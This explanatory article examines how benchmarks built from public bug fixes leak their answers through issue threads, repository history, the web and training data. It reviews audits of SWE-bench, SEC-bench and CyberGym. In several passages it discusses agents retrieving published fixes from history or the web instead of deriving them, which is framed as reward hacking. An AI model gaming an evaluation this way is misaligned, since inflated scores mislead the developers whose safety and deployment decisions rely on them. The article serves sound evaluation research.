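# Contamination and shortcuts in benchmarks built from public bug reports and fix commits

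## How a fixed bug becomes a benchmark task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which AI developers use to compare language models. Many of the best-known benchmarks for programming and computer security consist of real bugs in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read. In each task, a model receives a program that still contains the bug and has to either repair it or produce an input that triggers the bug. The programs' developers fixed these bugs in public, often years earlier, and the benchmark's builders return the code to its state just before the fix.

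The method produces realistic tasks at low cost, but it leaves a shortcut because a model may reproduce the published fix without working out what was wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that results from such evaluations inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, likewise describes a risk assessment that begins with capability evaluations.

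### The public record of a bug

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, which preserves every earlier version of every file, and many host it on the website GitHub. Someone who runs into a bug reports it there by opening an issue. The report and the comments below it make up the issue thread, where users describe what they did and what went wrong, and developers ask for details, guess at causes and sometimes post a trial fix.

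Developers change code through commits, each of which records a change to one or more files, along with its author, its date and a short message. The fix commit is the one that repaired the bug. Before a change enters the main version of the program, it usually goes through a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, this is a proposal that other developers can discuss line by line and run automated checks on before somebody merges it. Developers often write a word such as "fixes" and the issue number in the pull request's description, and GitHub then closes the issue automatically when the pull request is merged, according to *Linking a pull request to an issue*. A simple script can use these links to pair thousands of reports with their fixes without anyone reading them. When a benchmark keeps the developers' own fix as the reference answer, that fix is called the gold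 patch.

A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, has all of these parts. Django checks new usernames against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that the symbol at the end of the pattern also matches a line break, so a username could end in one. Grosse also proposed a corrected pattern. The developers closed the ticket as fixed after changing the closing symbol in two lines of one file. Django keeps its reports on its own tracker instead of GitHub, but the record is otherwise typical, and the bug later became a benchmark task.

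### The SWE-bench recipe

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 12 popular Python projects, using a method that later benchmarks followed. They collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that developers had merged, that named an issue they resolved, and that changed the project's test files. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the outcome. A contributor who adds one along with a repair has probably written it to check that repair. About 11,400 pull requests met all three conditions.

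Jimenez and colleagues then filtered the candidates by running the code. For each one, they installed the project as it stood before the pull request, added only the new tests, and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the change and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which is good evidence that the bug was present and that the developers' change removed it. They also dropped projects that would not install or run, leaving 2,294 tasks.

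Each task then has a visible part and a hidden part. The model sees the whole codebase at the commit on which the developers based their fix, and a problem statement taken from the issue, which averages 195 words. Jimenez and colleagues left out every comment written after the pull request's first commit "to avoid leakage of solution details". The hidden part is the pull request, which they split by file name. Changes to test files become the grading tests, and all other changes become the gold patch.

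To grade an answer, the harness (the software that sets up the task, runs the model and scores the result) applies the model's patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests. The tests that used to fail must now pass. Tests that passed both before and after the developers' own fix, the gold patch, must still pass, so that a model gets no credit for fixing the bug but breaking something else. The median task has 51 tests in this second group. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved. The harness never compares the model's patch with the gold patch. This is sensible, since most bugs have more than one good fix, but it also means that the harness cannot detect when the two patches are identical.

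An average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average gold patch touches 33 lines. Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit and understanding the fault. Copying does so much damage to these tasks because a model that already has the fix can skip both steps.

In 2023 the models worked from text alone. A search program picked files that seemed relevant, and the model read them and wrote a patch. The best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. Developers now run these benchmarks with agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a shell and a file editor. Most developers also moved to a cleaner set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified. To make it, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it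 a standard metric in the releases of leading models.

Jimenez and colleagues copied each repository with its full commit history so that later deletions by a project's owners could not break a task. This was harmless when models only read selected files, but an agent with a shell can read the history unless somebody removes it first. The researchers also compared models' results on tasks from before 2023 with their results on later ones, to check whether models were reproducing newer versions of the code from memory. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" in that way. But the best model in the comparison solved under 5% of the tasks in either period, so a difference would have been hard to detect, and the result cannot be extended to the far stronger models that came later.

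### What security benchmarks change

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. In C and C++ programs, many vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. These errors often have no visible effect, so developers build a special version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory operations while the program runs and stops it at the first violation. The crash message, or sanitizer report, usually lists the functions involved. An input or small program that triggers the vulnerability is called a proof of concept, or PoC.

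Security benchmarks use these two things the way SWE-bench uses the issue and its tests. Their main source is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on large numbers of random inputs and had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. It stores a PoC for each vulnerability and keeps re-running it to check whether the developers have fixed the vulnerability.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) starts from these records. OSS-Fuzz gives the day a PoC stopped working, and Shi and colleagues run a binary search over that day's commits to find the first one at which the PoC no longer triggers the vulnerability. This is the fix commit, and the version just before it is normally the last vulnerable one. They rebuild both versions and confirm that the PoC crashes only the older one. This check works like SWE-bench's failing and passing tests, with a crash in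 place of a failed test. The benchmark holds 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, and its repairs are even smaller relative to their codebases, with a median repair of seven lines and a median codebase of about 613,000 lines.

A patch that disables the whole feature also stops the crash, so the absence of a crash is weak evidence of a good repair. Shi and colleagues therefore run the project's own tests as well as the PoC. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, also run the developer's test, which the developers added in the fix commit to check the behaviour they intended.

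Some security tasks require the agent to reproduce a vulnerability rather than repair it. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes both patching and reproduction tasks, while *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mainly requires a PoC that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. In a reproduction task, the hidden answer is the PoC rather than the fix commit, but the commit is still a strong hint because the lines that the developers changed show roughly where the flaw lies. In CyberGym-E2E, the agent has to find a vulnerability, write a PoC for it and then patch it. A separate patch-only version supplies the PoC and the crash log.

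### Where the published answer survives

In all of these benchmarks, developers published the fix before anyone turned the bug into a task. Builders cannot avoid this by choosing bugs more carefully, because they need the published fix at every stage: it shows that the bug was resolved, identifies the earlier version of the code to restore, and supplies the tests or repaired code needed for grading. The people in the original discussion also had no reason to keep the report separate from the fix. As OpenAI notes, people wrote these issues and pull requests to work together, and others later turned them into test questions. Builders can withhold the benchmark's own copy of the gold patch, but other copies remain and can reach a model in four ways.

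- The report may contain the fix or a direct description of it, as Grosse's did in its opening lines, where a cut-off on later comments cannot catch it.
- The repository and the rest of the agent's working environment may still hold the fix commit, in the project's history or in files that the harness left behind.
- The web has the pull request and every later release of the program, and anyone can read the corrected username pattern in the source code that Django publishes with its documentation.
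- The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may encode the fix if the training data included it, and in OpenAI's audit Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username patch from little more than the task's identifier.

The first route is usually called solution leakage. The second and third are both runtime leakage, since the agent reaches the fix while it works, and the fourth is training contamination. Whoever builds the benchmark can edit the reports to prevent solution leakage, and whoever runs it can limit runtime leakage by stripping the repository's history and cutting the network connection. Only the model's developer decides what goes into the training data, so an outside benchmark builder can do little about training contamination except choose bugs repaired after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Le and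 colleagues describe web search and repository history as two ways to reach the same fix, and warn that blocking only one is insufficient.

### Copying and deriving

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain separates runs in which an agent retrieved the known fix from runs in which it derived one. To derive the username fix, a model has to find the pattern in Django's code, see why it lets a line break through, and choose a symbol that does not. A model that copies the fix only has to find the corrected line somewhere and paste it in. The two patches can be identical, and both will pass the tests. The trajectory, the full log of an agent's steps and tool calls, will often include the lookup on the web or in the repository, but there may be no lookup to find if the model remembers the fix from training.

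In ordinary work, a developer who learns that a bug has already been fixed should use that fix, which other people have reviewed and which is probably better than a new attempt. Le and colleagues make this point about an agent that searched a project's history for an earlier fix to a related bug and followed it closely. They write that a developer with the same task would have done the same, and they blame the benchmark for shipping the history along with the bug.

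People read the score as an estimate of how well a model will handle other bugs, especially open bugs with no published fix. Only the ability to derive a fix carries over to those bugs, because there is no existing fix to find, so a test of reasoning has to prevent models from looking fixes up. Jain accepts that evaluations of how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase may allow access to the web and the repository history, and objects only when that access changes what the score means.

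It is harder to decide whether a fix suggested in the bug report itself is a flaw in the benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, argue that it is not, because real users often suggest fixes and many projects' report forms ask for them, so a benchmark without any would be less like real work. This is a good argument if the benchmark is meant to measure how useful a model will be to a maintainer, who normally receives some reports with suggested fixes, but a poor one if it is meant to measure whether the model can find the cause of a bug by itself. Brand and Denain themselves advise readers to keep the suggested fixes in mind when interpreting the scores.

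## Fixes disclosed in the bug report and its comments

People write in issue threads to get bugs fixed, and explaining the fix is often the quickest way to do that. A reporter may already have read the source code and found the cause. One Django user reported that the framework sometimes dropped the sorting instructions from database queries written over several lines. The user named the function responsible and suggested a temporary fix, two lines of code that put the query on a single line before the function processed it. Aleithan's York University thesis *SWE-Bench+* (2025) reproduces the report as an example of a leaked solution.

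The developers who maintain a project usually reply in the comments. They may post a candidate patch and ask the reporter to test it, or explain what the fix has to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a maintainer's comment contains the decisive condition. Once the project merges a fix, someone closes the issue and links to the fix.

How easily a benchmark builder can exclude a disclosed fix depends on when it was posted. A link to the finished fix comes last, so a cut-off date removes it. Candidate patches come before the final fix, so the builder has to drop earlier comments to exclude them too. The reporter's suggestion is the hardest to exclude because it is part of the bug description, which the task needs.

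### Degrees of disclosure

Disclosures range from the whole answer to a small clue, and each leaves the model a different amount of work.

| What the thread contains | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| The complete patch | Apply it, and ideally check that it is right |
| A link to the fix | Almost nothing if the agent can open the link or find the same commit in the repository; otherwise the whole repair |
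| A fragment of corrected code | Find where the fragment belongs, fit it to the surrounding code, and look for other places with the same fault |
| A description of the change in words | Find the place, if the text does not name it, and write the code |
| The name of the faulty function or file | Work out why the code there is wrong and design a repair |

A written description can reveal as much of a fix as code does. Another Django report in Aleithan's thesis concerns a security flaw that kept password-reset links valid after a user changed their email address. The reporter wrote that the fix was to add the email address to the value from which Django computes the link's token, and named the method involved. The report contains no corrected code, but its diagnosis is complete. The only remaining difficulty, which the report also mentioned, was that some user accounts have no email address.

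The name of a function or file is different, because a good bug report often has to include it. When a Python program fails, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time, and users are right to include it in their reports. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired 199 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with ordinary bug fixes outside SWE-bench from the same projects. A file that the fix changed was named in 31.7% of the benchmark's reports and 28.6% of the ordinary reports. Clues to the fix's location are therefore about as common in the benchmark as in normal work, and removing them all would make the tasks less realistic.

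Yang and colleagues use a narrow rule for leaked code. A report discloses the fix if it contains a whole line of code that the fix adds, ignoring spacing, and that line has at least five tokens (separate words or symbols) and 20 characters. Anyone can apply this rule and get the same result, but it misses the password-reset report. Applying a rule broad enough to catch that report takes a human reader's judgement. Much of the disagreement over how common leaks are comes from the choice between narrow and broad rules.

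### What SWE-Bench+ counted

*SWE-Bench+*, which Aleithan and colleagues published in 2024 and Aleithan later revised for a thesis, is an early and much-cited count of disclosed fixes. It examined SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. At the time, this pair had the highest score of any open-source entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard, with 286 of 2,294 tasks (12.47%) marked as solved.

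The researchers kept the 251 patches whose test logs showed that every test had passed. Three developers with a background in Python then compared each patch with the gold patch and read the issue it came from, settling disagreements by discussion. They recorded a solution leak where the issue description or comments clearly outlined the fix. The thesis also has a category of hint leaks, for partial or indirect suggestions that point towards the fix. The developers judged a separate group of patches to be wrong, incomplete or made in an unrelated place. These had passed because the tests were too weak to catch them.

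In the 2024 version, 32.67% of the successful patches had a solution leaked in the bug report or its comments, and another 31.08% passed weak tests. Excluding both groups lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The thesis changes the two shares to 33.47% and 24.70%, and the filtered score to 4.58%. Its 33.47% covers 84 patches, 57 with the solution stated outright and 27 with a hint, so the share with an outright solution is about 23%.

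The headline result overstates how much of the fall in the score is due to leakage. The log check had removed 35 patches before the search for leaks, leaving 251 confirmed successes, or 10.94% of the benchmark. Removing only the 84 patches with leaks from these would leave 7.28%. Even this figure is too harsh because it assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks without the leaks. It also keeps the leaky tasks that the agent failed in the total, while no longer counting the ones it solved as successes.

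Aleithan tested the assumption on a stronger agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o. Of the 94 tasks this agent had solved, 64 had some kind of leak. Aleithan removed the leaked text by hand and ran the agent again, and it still solved 39 of the 64. The removal may not explain all 25 failures, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the thesis does not report a second run on the unedited reports. The editing also removed descriptions of the expected behaviour, which an agent may need in order to know what to build.

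The thesis misreads one part of this result. After the removal, the agent solved 11 of the 16 tasks that had contained only an outright solution, compared with 25 of the 45 that had contained only hints. Aleithan concludes from the higher rate that outright solutions were more useful to the model. But the agent no longer had those solutions, so a high rate would mean that it had needed them less. With groups this small, the difference may well be chance. (The breakdown by type also adds up to 37 solved tasks rather than 39.)

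The count of weak tests is less reliable than the count of leaks. One patch that the thesis presents as wrong but passing lets Django reverse an ordered set. The gold patch reverses a dictionary and the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys, which gives the same output in Python, although the thesis calls the outputs entirely different. In a second example, the thesis faults a patch for omitting error handling that the file already contained. Aleithan also had GPT-4 write additional tests for the suspect patches. This produced usable tests for 31 patches, and only six of those patches failed any.

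### Which comments the model sees

A more important objection concerns whether SWE-agent received the comments. *SWE-Bench+* counts a fix in the comments as a leak on the grounds that models receive the comments along with the report, but SWE-bench stores the two separately. According to the *Dataset Card for "SWE-bench_oracle"*, which documents one version of the data, the "problem_statement" field holds the title and body of the issue. The "hints_text" field holds comments made on the issue before the date of the first commit in the pull request that fixed it.

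SWE-bench's maintainers said in a reply on the project's GitHub page that leaderboard entries may not use the second field in any way. They acknowledged that their original paper had not spelled this out. In the paper's appendix, Jimenez and colleagues do say that none of their experiments used the field. But the same appendix opens with an overview that includes the earlier comments in the problem statement, and only a later passage separates them, so a reader could easily get this wrong.

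Other evaluators also describe the model's input as the issue without its comments. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the engineers reviewing tasks for SWE-bench Verified not to read the discussion below an issue, since the model would receive only the main text. Brand and Denain list the repository and the issue's title and body as the model's only inputs. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), which runs agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, states that its prompt includes the issue description and omits the comments field.

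The ban matters because the date rule alone would not keep fixes out of the field. If a maintainer posted a candidate patch a week before opening the pull request, the patch meets the date rule and is included. A developer who gives the field to an agent, perhaps assuming it is a normal part of the task, may therefore also reveal the fix.

The objection is correct for fixes that appear only in the comments, which cannot raise an official score. The thesis gives one figure, 33.47%, for descriptions and comments together, so it is unclear how much of that figure the objection removes. The objection does not apply to fixes in the body of the report, which every model reads.

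### Leaks in the body of the report

The thesis's example of an outright leak belongs to this second group. It is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which the thesis cites as issue 16669. SWE-bench names its tasks after the pull request instead of the issue, so the dataset lists the bug as task 16766, and a search for the issue number finds nothing. Critics of *SWE-Bench+* looked up the task and found the proposed solution in the problem statement, so an agent that obeyed the leaderboard's rules would still have seen it. This leak is real, although Aleithan is wrong about the comments in general.

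*Agentless* (2024), a paper about a repair tool of the same name, gives the best estimate of how common such cases are. It compared the issue descriptions, excluding comments, of all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with the developers' patches. The exact patch appeared in 4.3% of the descriptions, and another 9.7% described every step of the solution in words. A further 7.7% gave some of the steps, and 73.3% gave no solution. The remaining 5.0% proposed a solution that differed from the developers' own, so a model that always copied the report's suggestion would sometimes fail.

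On this count, about one task in seven gives the whole solution in text that the model is supposed to read. The thesis reports a much higher share among the 54 of the same 300 tasks that SWE-agent solved. Of these, 18 had an outright solution and three had a hint, or 39% together. The two results are compatible because tasks that disclose the fix are easier, so they make up more of the solved tasks than of the whole benchmark, and because the thesis also counted disclosures in comments. *Agentless* supports the first explanation, as every tool it examined solved a larger share of the tasks whose descriptions gave steps towards a solution.

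Descriptions gave clues to the location more often than they gave solutions. Fewer than 10% identified the exact lines to change, but about a third gave some indication of the function and half gave some indication of the file, even if only through a keyword the model could search for. Tools did best when the description stated the location in words, next best when it included a stack trace, and worst when it gave no clue. These clues shorten the search for the right place to edit, but the model still has to find out what is wrong there.

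Aleithan's thesis screened the tasks automatically and produced a much higher estimate of leakage. GPT-4 read each task's problem statement and comments and labeled the task as having an outright solution, a hint or neither. A manual check on SWE-bench Lite put the accuracy of this method at 86%. Screening the full benchmark left only 707 of the 2,294 tasks, which would mean that more than two-thirds of SWE-bench tasks leak a solution or a hint. Including the comments probably explains part of the gap from the *Agentless* count, and a loose definition of a hint probably explains another part. One worked example given to GPT-4 quotes a typo and its correction and is labeled a hint, although the accompanying explanation describes the solution as explicit.

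The review that produced SWE-bench Verified was not designed to find leaks. OpenAI asked the engineers whether each issue was well specified, whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution, and how long the work would take. It did not ask whether the report gave the fix away, although engineers could mention this under a general question about "other major issues". A report that contains its own fix would do well on the first question, because the best rating is for issues where it is clear what a successful solution requires. The selection may even have favoured leaks slightly. Among the 112 SWE-bench Verified tasks that SWE-agent solved, Aleithan found outright solutions in 30 and hints in 13, or 38% together, compared with 33% for the full benchmark. The difference is small, and these counts also include leaks in comments.

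Benchmark builders can also introduce a leak when they rewrite a report to make it clearer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revised an earlier benchmark, starting with an audit in which a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. The audit checked for six faults, including test or solution details copied into the instructions. It treated very long lists of requirements as a warning sign because they often transcribed the reference patch. In such a task, the original reporter may have disclosed nothing, so checking the public issue thread would not reveal the leak.

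### Security reports

Much less is known about threads on vulnerabilities. The password-reset report shows that people propose fixes for security bugs as they do for other bugs, but it comes from a general benchmark, and a single case can't show how common this is. *SWE-Bench+* and *Agentless* reported the share of Python bug threads that disclose a fix. Lee and colleagues inspected the reports they used for SEC-bench, but nobody appears to have published that share for security threads.

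Those percentages are a poor guide to security benchmarks, where many reports come from automated services such as OSS-Fuzz. When such a service finds a memory error, its record starts with an input and a sanitizer report, and no human reporter suggests a patch. The sanitizer report names functions, so most of these tasks start at the lowest degree of disclosure. However, the named functions may not include the one that needs fixing. A sanitizer stops the program where the invalid access happens, but the mistake that caused it, such as a wrongly calculated length, may be in another function that ran much earlier.

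Developers may then discuss the crash in a separate thread, where they may post a trial patch or link the fix commit. A benchmark avoids these disclosures if it gives the agent only the crash message. If it also includes the discussion, it needs the same checks as SWE-bench, on both the opening report and the comments.

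## Removing the fix from a report while keeping the discussion

A benchmark builder who finds a fix in an issue thread can delete the fix, replace the thread with new text, withhold the thread, or drop the task. Each option has a drawback, because the sentences that reveal a fix often also explain the bug, and an agent may need that explanation to do the task properly.

### Deleting patches by hand

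SEC-bench is an example of a benchmark that edits reports. Lee and colleagues started with 38,201 candidates across 7,926 projects in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They collected bug reports from GitHub and other trackers and kept the 4,836 candidates with enough documentation. They then set up an environment for each program and kept the 898 candidates that had a sanitizer report.

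Three language-model agents tried to reconstruct each of these 898 vulnerabilities. The first compiled the old version of the program, the second found or wrote a PoC that reproduced the reported crash, and the third assembled a patch from the developers' commits, or wrote its own if no suitable commit existed. Each agent ran only if the one before it had succeeded. Their success rates were 81.7%, 39.4% and 69.2%, which left 200 reconstructed vulnerabilities at an average cost of $0.87 each. The second agent failed most often because many reports contain no PoC, or only an inaccurate or outdated one. The selection therefore favours bugs with detailed reports. Such reports are probably also more likely than average to contain a diagnosis or a trial patch, so the selection may have made the leakage problem worse.

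Two of the researchers, both with more than five years of experience in security engineering, then inspected every report for official patch information, such as fix commits or pieces of corrected code, which an agent could copy or apply directly. They found it in reports taken from GitHub issues, where developers had discussed the bug with the reporter and offered candidate patches. The two researchers deleted the patches and kept the rest of the discussion. Lee and colleagues justify keeping it on the grounds that security engineers often need such discussions to write a good patch.

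The resulting reports average 921 words, compared with 195 in SWE-bench, and the longest has 4,406. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the sanitizer reports, so the length is a poor measure of how much human discussion is left.

An agent receives the edited report only when its task is to patch the vulnerability. When it has to reproduce the vulnerability, it gets only the sanitizer's error message. This distinction is sensible because a developer's explanation of the cause would help an agent write a PoC even if the explanation contained no patch. In the patching task, the agent also has a working PoC to check its repair against. The best agent patched 34.0% of the vulnerabilities and reproduced 18.0%.

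The rule published by Lee and colleagues removes fixes that someone posted directly, whether as complete patches, links to the fix or fragments of corrected code. They do not say what they did with fixes described in words. A comment explaining which check is missing looks like ordinary discussion, so it probably stayed. Editing the report also leaves the repository's history unchanged.

### Rewriting the commit message

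CyberGym starts from the developers' message on the fix commit instead of the issue thread, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to process it in two steps. The model first rejects messages that are too vague or that cover several issues. A message must include a full sentence about the vulnerability or its fix, or give the location, so "Fix illegal memory access" is rejected.

GPT-4.1 then rewrites each remaining message as a description of the vulnerability. It keeps the technical content, including any function and file names, and leaves out issue numbers, references to OSS-Fuzz and any mention of how to fix the program. The median description is 24 words long, and the longest is 158.

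One description states that a module "does not properly check the length of uncompressed data", which can cause a memory error. It doesn't mention a repair, but the obvious one is to check the length properly. Many vulnerabilities are missing checks, and describing what is missing comes close to describing the fix. This would be a serious weakness in a patching benchmark, but it matters less in CyberGym, where the agent still has to construct an input that reaches the unchecked code.

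Wang and colleagues also use the material they hold back to set four levels of difficulty:

- **Level 0:** the agent receives only the vulnerable code.
- **Level 1:** it also receives the rewritten description. This is the standard setting.
- **Level 2:** it also receives the stack trace of the crash, with function names, source files and line numbers.
- **Level 3:** it also receives the developers' patch and the repaired code.

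Level 3 deliberately includes the fix. It imitates the period after a developer has released a patch but before most users have installed it, when attackers study the patch to work out what it repaired. GPT-4.1, using the OpenHands agent, succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1. With the stack trace and the patch, its success rate was much higher than at Level 1.

The improvement from Level 0 to Level 1 overstates how much the description helps an agent understand the bug, because part of the improvement comes from the agent knowing which bug to look for. An agent at Level 0 may find a real vulnerability that the patch did not fix, but it gets no credit because its PoC also crashes the patched version.

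These success rates are also out of date. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks at Level 1, and it passed 85.3%.

### Withholding the report

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the report out of the task. The benchmark has 344 vulnerabilities, 137 in the Linux kernel and the rest in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. It still requires a public report, a PoC and a linked fix for every task, to rebuild the vulnerable version and confirm that the fix works, but it uses them only to build and grade the task.

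The agent receives the source paths to examine, the class of vulnerability, the type of error that the PoC should produce, and instructions for running a candidate PoC. It does not receive the original PoC or the location of the underlying mistake. It has 90 minutes to read the code and write a PoC, and it may not use fuzzing, the random-input testing that OSS-Fuzz does.

The source paths are still a hint because they show the agent where to start in V8, SpiderMonkey or the kernel, each of which has millions of lines of code. How much they help depends on whether they point to a few files or to a large part of the program. Starting from the paths is still much harder than starting from a description of the bug, but a strong agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58.4%).

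Builders of patching benchmarks cannot copy this method directly, because they have to tell the agent which bug to repair by giving it at least a crash or a description of the wrong behaviour.

### Dropping leaky tasks

The remaining option is to exclude reports that disclose a fix instead of editing them, as Aleithan's automatic screen did for SWE-bench. This avoids the errors that editing can introduce, but it shrinks the benchmark and can change the mix of tasks. For example, if developers explain their diagnosis more often in threads about difficult bugs, a strict screen would remove many of the most informative tasks.

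*SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screens reports to confirm that they describe bugs exposing sensitive information, such as passwords or personal records, rather than to remove the fix. The researchers started with 157,730 pairs of issues and pull requests and used fixed rules to reduce these to 28,574. A language model then selected 940 that seemed to describe such a bug. Two researchers read all 940 and confirmed a bug only if they could identify the exposed information, how it got out and who should not have seen it. This left 210 bugs, and running the tests reduced them to the final 161.

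None of these steps checks whether the issue report reveals the fix. The report becomes the task description, as in SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues block network access and remove all later commits from the repository, which prevents two other ways of finding the fix. They could have checked for disclosed fixes with little extra work, because two people were already reading every candidate.

### The methods applied to one thread

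In a fictional example, a user of an image library reports that it crashes on a damaged file, and attaches the file and a sanitizer report that names the function `copy_row`. A maintainer replies that another function, `read_header`, accepts any image width, even one larger than the memory set aside for a row. The maintainer posts a trial patch that adds the missing check. The user tests it and finds that images with a width of zero now cause an error. These images used to open as blank pages, and the user asks for the old behaviour back. The maintainer corrects the patch, merges it with the message "read_header: reject widths larger than the row buffer", and links to the commit.

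| Part of the fictional thread | SEC-bench (patching) | CyberGym (Level 1) | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer report naming `copy_row` | Stays | Absent | Only the type of error stays |
| Damaged image file | Stays, as the PoC | Absent | Absent |
| Comment that `read_header` accepts any width | Stays | Stays in substance, through the commit message | Absent |
| Trial patch | Deleted | Absent | Absent |
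| Request that images of width zero still open | Stays | Absent | Absent |
| Link to the fix commit | Deleted | Absent | Absent |

Under SEC-bench's rule, the agent has to write the check itself, but the maintainer has already told it where the check belongs and what it should compare. The report also keeps the comment about blank pages. Without that comment, the agent might reject images of width zero, which would stop the crash but break a feature. Lee and colleagues wanted to preserve this kind of information.

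CyberGym's description would state that `read_header` accepts widths larger than the row buffer. That would give the agent a good starting point for a PoC, and the request about blank pages would not help it write one anyway. In SEC-bench Pro, the agent would learn only where the image-reading code is and that it should look for an out-of-bounds read.

The opening report contains no corrected code, so a screen that checked only that report would keep the task. If the screen covered the whole thread, it would find the trial patch and drop the task.

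### Function names that remain

Lee and colleagues, three of whom also built SEC-bench, argue in SEC-bench Pro that the older security benchmarks still give the agent too much information. SEC-bench's sanitizer reports and CyberGym's descriptions can name the vulnerable function, which removes uncertainty that a security engineer would face in practice.

The objection is accurate for CyberGym. Its filter accepts a message that gives only the location, and Wang and colleagues state that descriptions include the vulnerability's approximate location, type and cause. In one successful run they describe, the agent spent its first four steps searching the source code for keywords from the description, which named the vulnerable function and the condition that triggers the bug.

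Whether this is a flaw depends on the work the benchmark represents. SEC-bench Pro is closer to the search for unknown vulnerabilities, where no report exists yet. Someone reproducing or repairing a reported vulnerability usually has the report. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which respondents considered the exact location of the vulnerable code necessary for a complete report.

A function name is also far from a complete answer. Lee and colleagues gave SEC-bench's patching agents the function calls leading to each crash, and the best agent still failed on about two-thirds of the tasks. For one vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, an agent traced the problem to one file, but the reference patch changed three.

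### Descriptions of the wrong bug

New text can also be wrong. In November 2026, Ding and Wu checked all 1,507 CyberGym tasks for consistency. They treated the bug behind each original crash report as the intended target, then checked whether the description and the patch concerned that bug and whether the patched version had removed it.

A language model assessed every task twice and gave the same label both times for 1,400 of them. Two experts re-examined each of the other 107, and a third decided when they disagreed. Reviewers who could not see the labels also assessed 90 of the 1,400, which led Ding and Wu to change two labels. The final labels marked 338 tasks, or 22.4%, as inconsistent.

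| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The repaired version still contains part of the intended bug | 178 |
| The description and the patch both concern a different bug | 110 |
| The description is broad enough to cover another, unrepaired bug | 27 |
| The description is misleading, but the patch is right | 14 |
| The patch is unrelated, but the description is right | 9 |

More than half of the inconsistent tasks have an incomplete repair, which has nothing to do with the wording, so the 22.4% is not an error rate for rewritten descriptions. The description is at fault in 151 tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark, counting the broad descriptions.

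Even these 151 cases are weak evidence against GPT-4.1's rewriting. In the largest group, the description and the patch agree, so the mistake probably came earlier, when someone paired the crash with the wrong commit. Ding and Wu traced two such cases to ARVO, a collection of OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities that supplied most of CyberGym's tasks. One concerns QEMU, a program that emulates computers. ARVO's record links a crash in an emulated network device to a commit that changes how QEMU calculates where to load a program in memory, so even an accurate rewrite of that commit's message would describe the wrong bug.

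Some of the misleading descriptions also came from the developers. The cases that Ding and Wu inspected include a commit message naming the wrong function and messages developers had reused from another change.

Wang and colleagues had checked the descriptions themselves and found no such problem. Two of them reviewed a sample of 300 commit messages, half of which GPT-4.1 had accepted. In every rewritten description they examined, the model had kept the essential technical content and removed the details of the patch. But this check compares each description with its commit message, so a description that accurately repeats a wrong message passes. Finding the error requires comparing the description with the crash itself.

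The agent cannot make that comparison at Level 1 because it does not receive the crash report. In a full issue thread, the stack trace or a later comment might contradict a wrong function name, but a 24-word description rarely contains anything that would expose the mistake. This is a disadvantage of replacing the thread with a summary.

The errors seem to affect scores. GLM-5.3 passed 90.0% of the tasks where Ding and Wu found no inconsistency, but only 63.6% of those where the description and patch concerned another bug. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so the wrong descriptions may not explain the whole gap.

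Some PoCs also passed by triggering a bug other than the intended one. Ding and Wu assessed which bug each PoC had triggered, mostly by comparing crash reports and having a language model review the unclear cases. In the tasks whose description and patch concerned another bug, 28 of the 70 passing PoCs had triggered an unintended bug, compared with 39 of 1,052 in the consistent tasks. Nobody has independently checked these judgements, but the difference is large and in the direction expected if agents followed the wrong descriptions.

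### Tasks that no longer say enough

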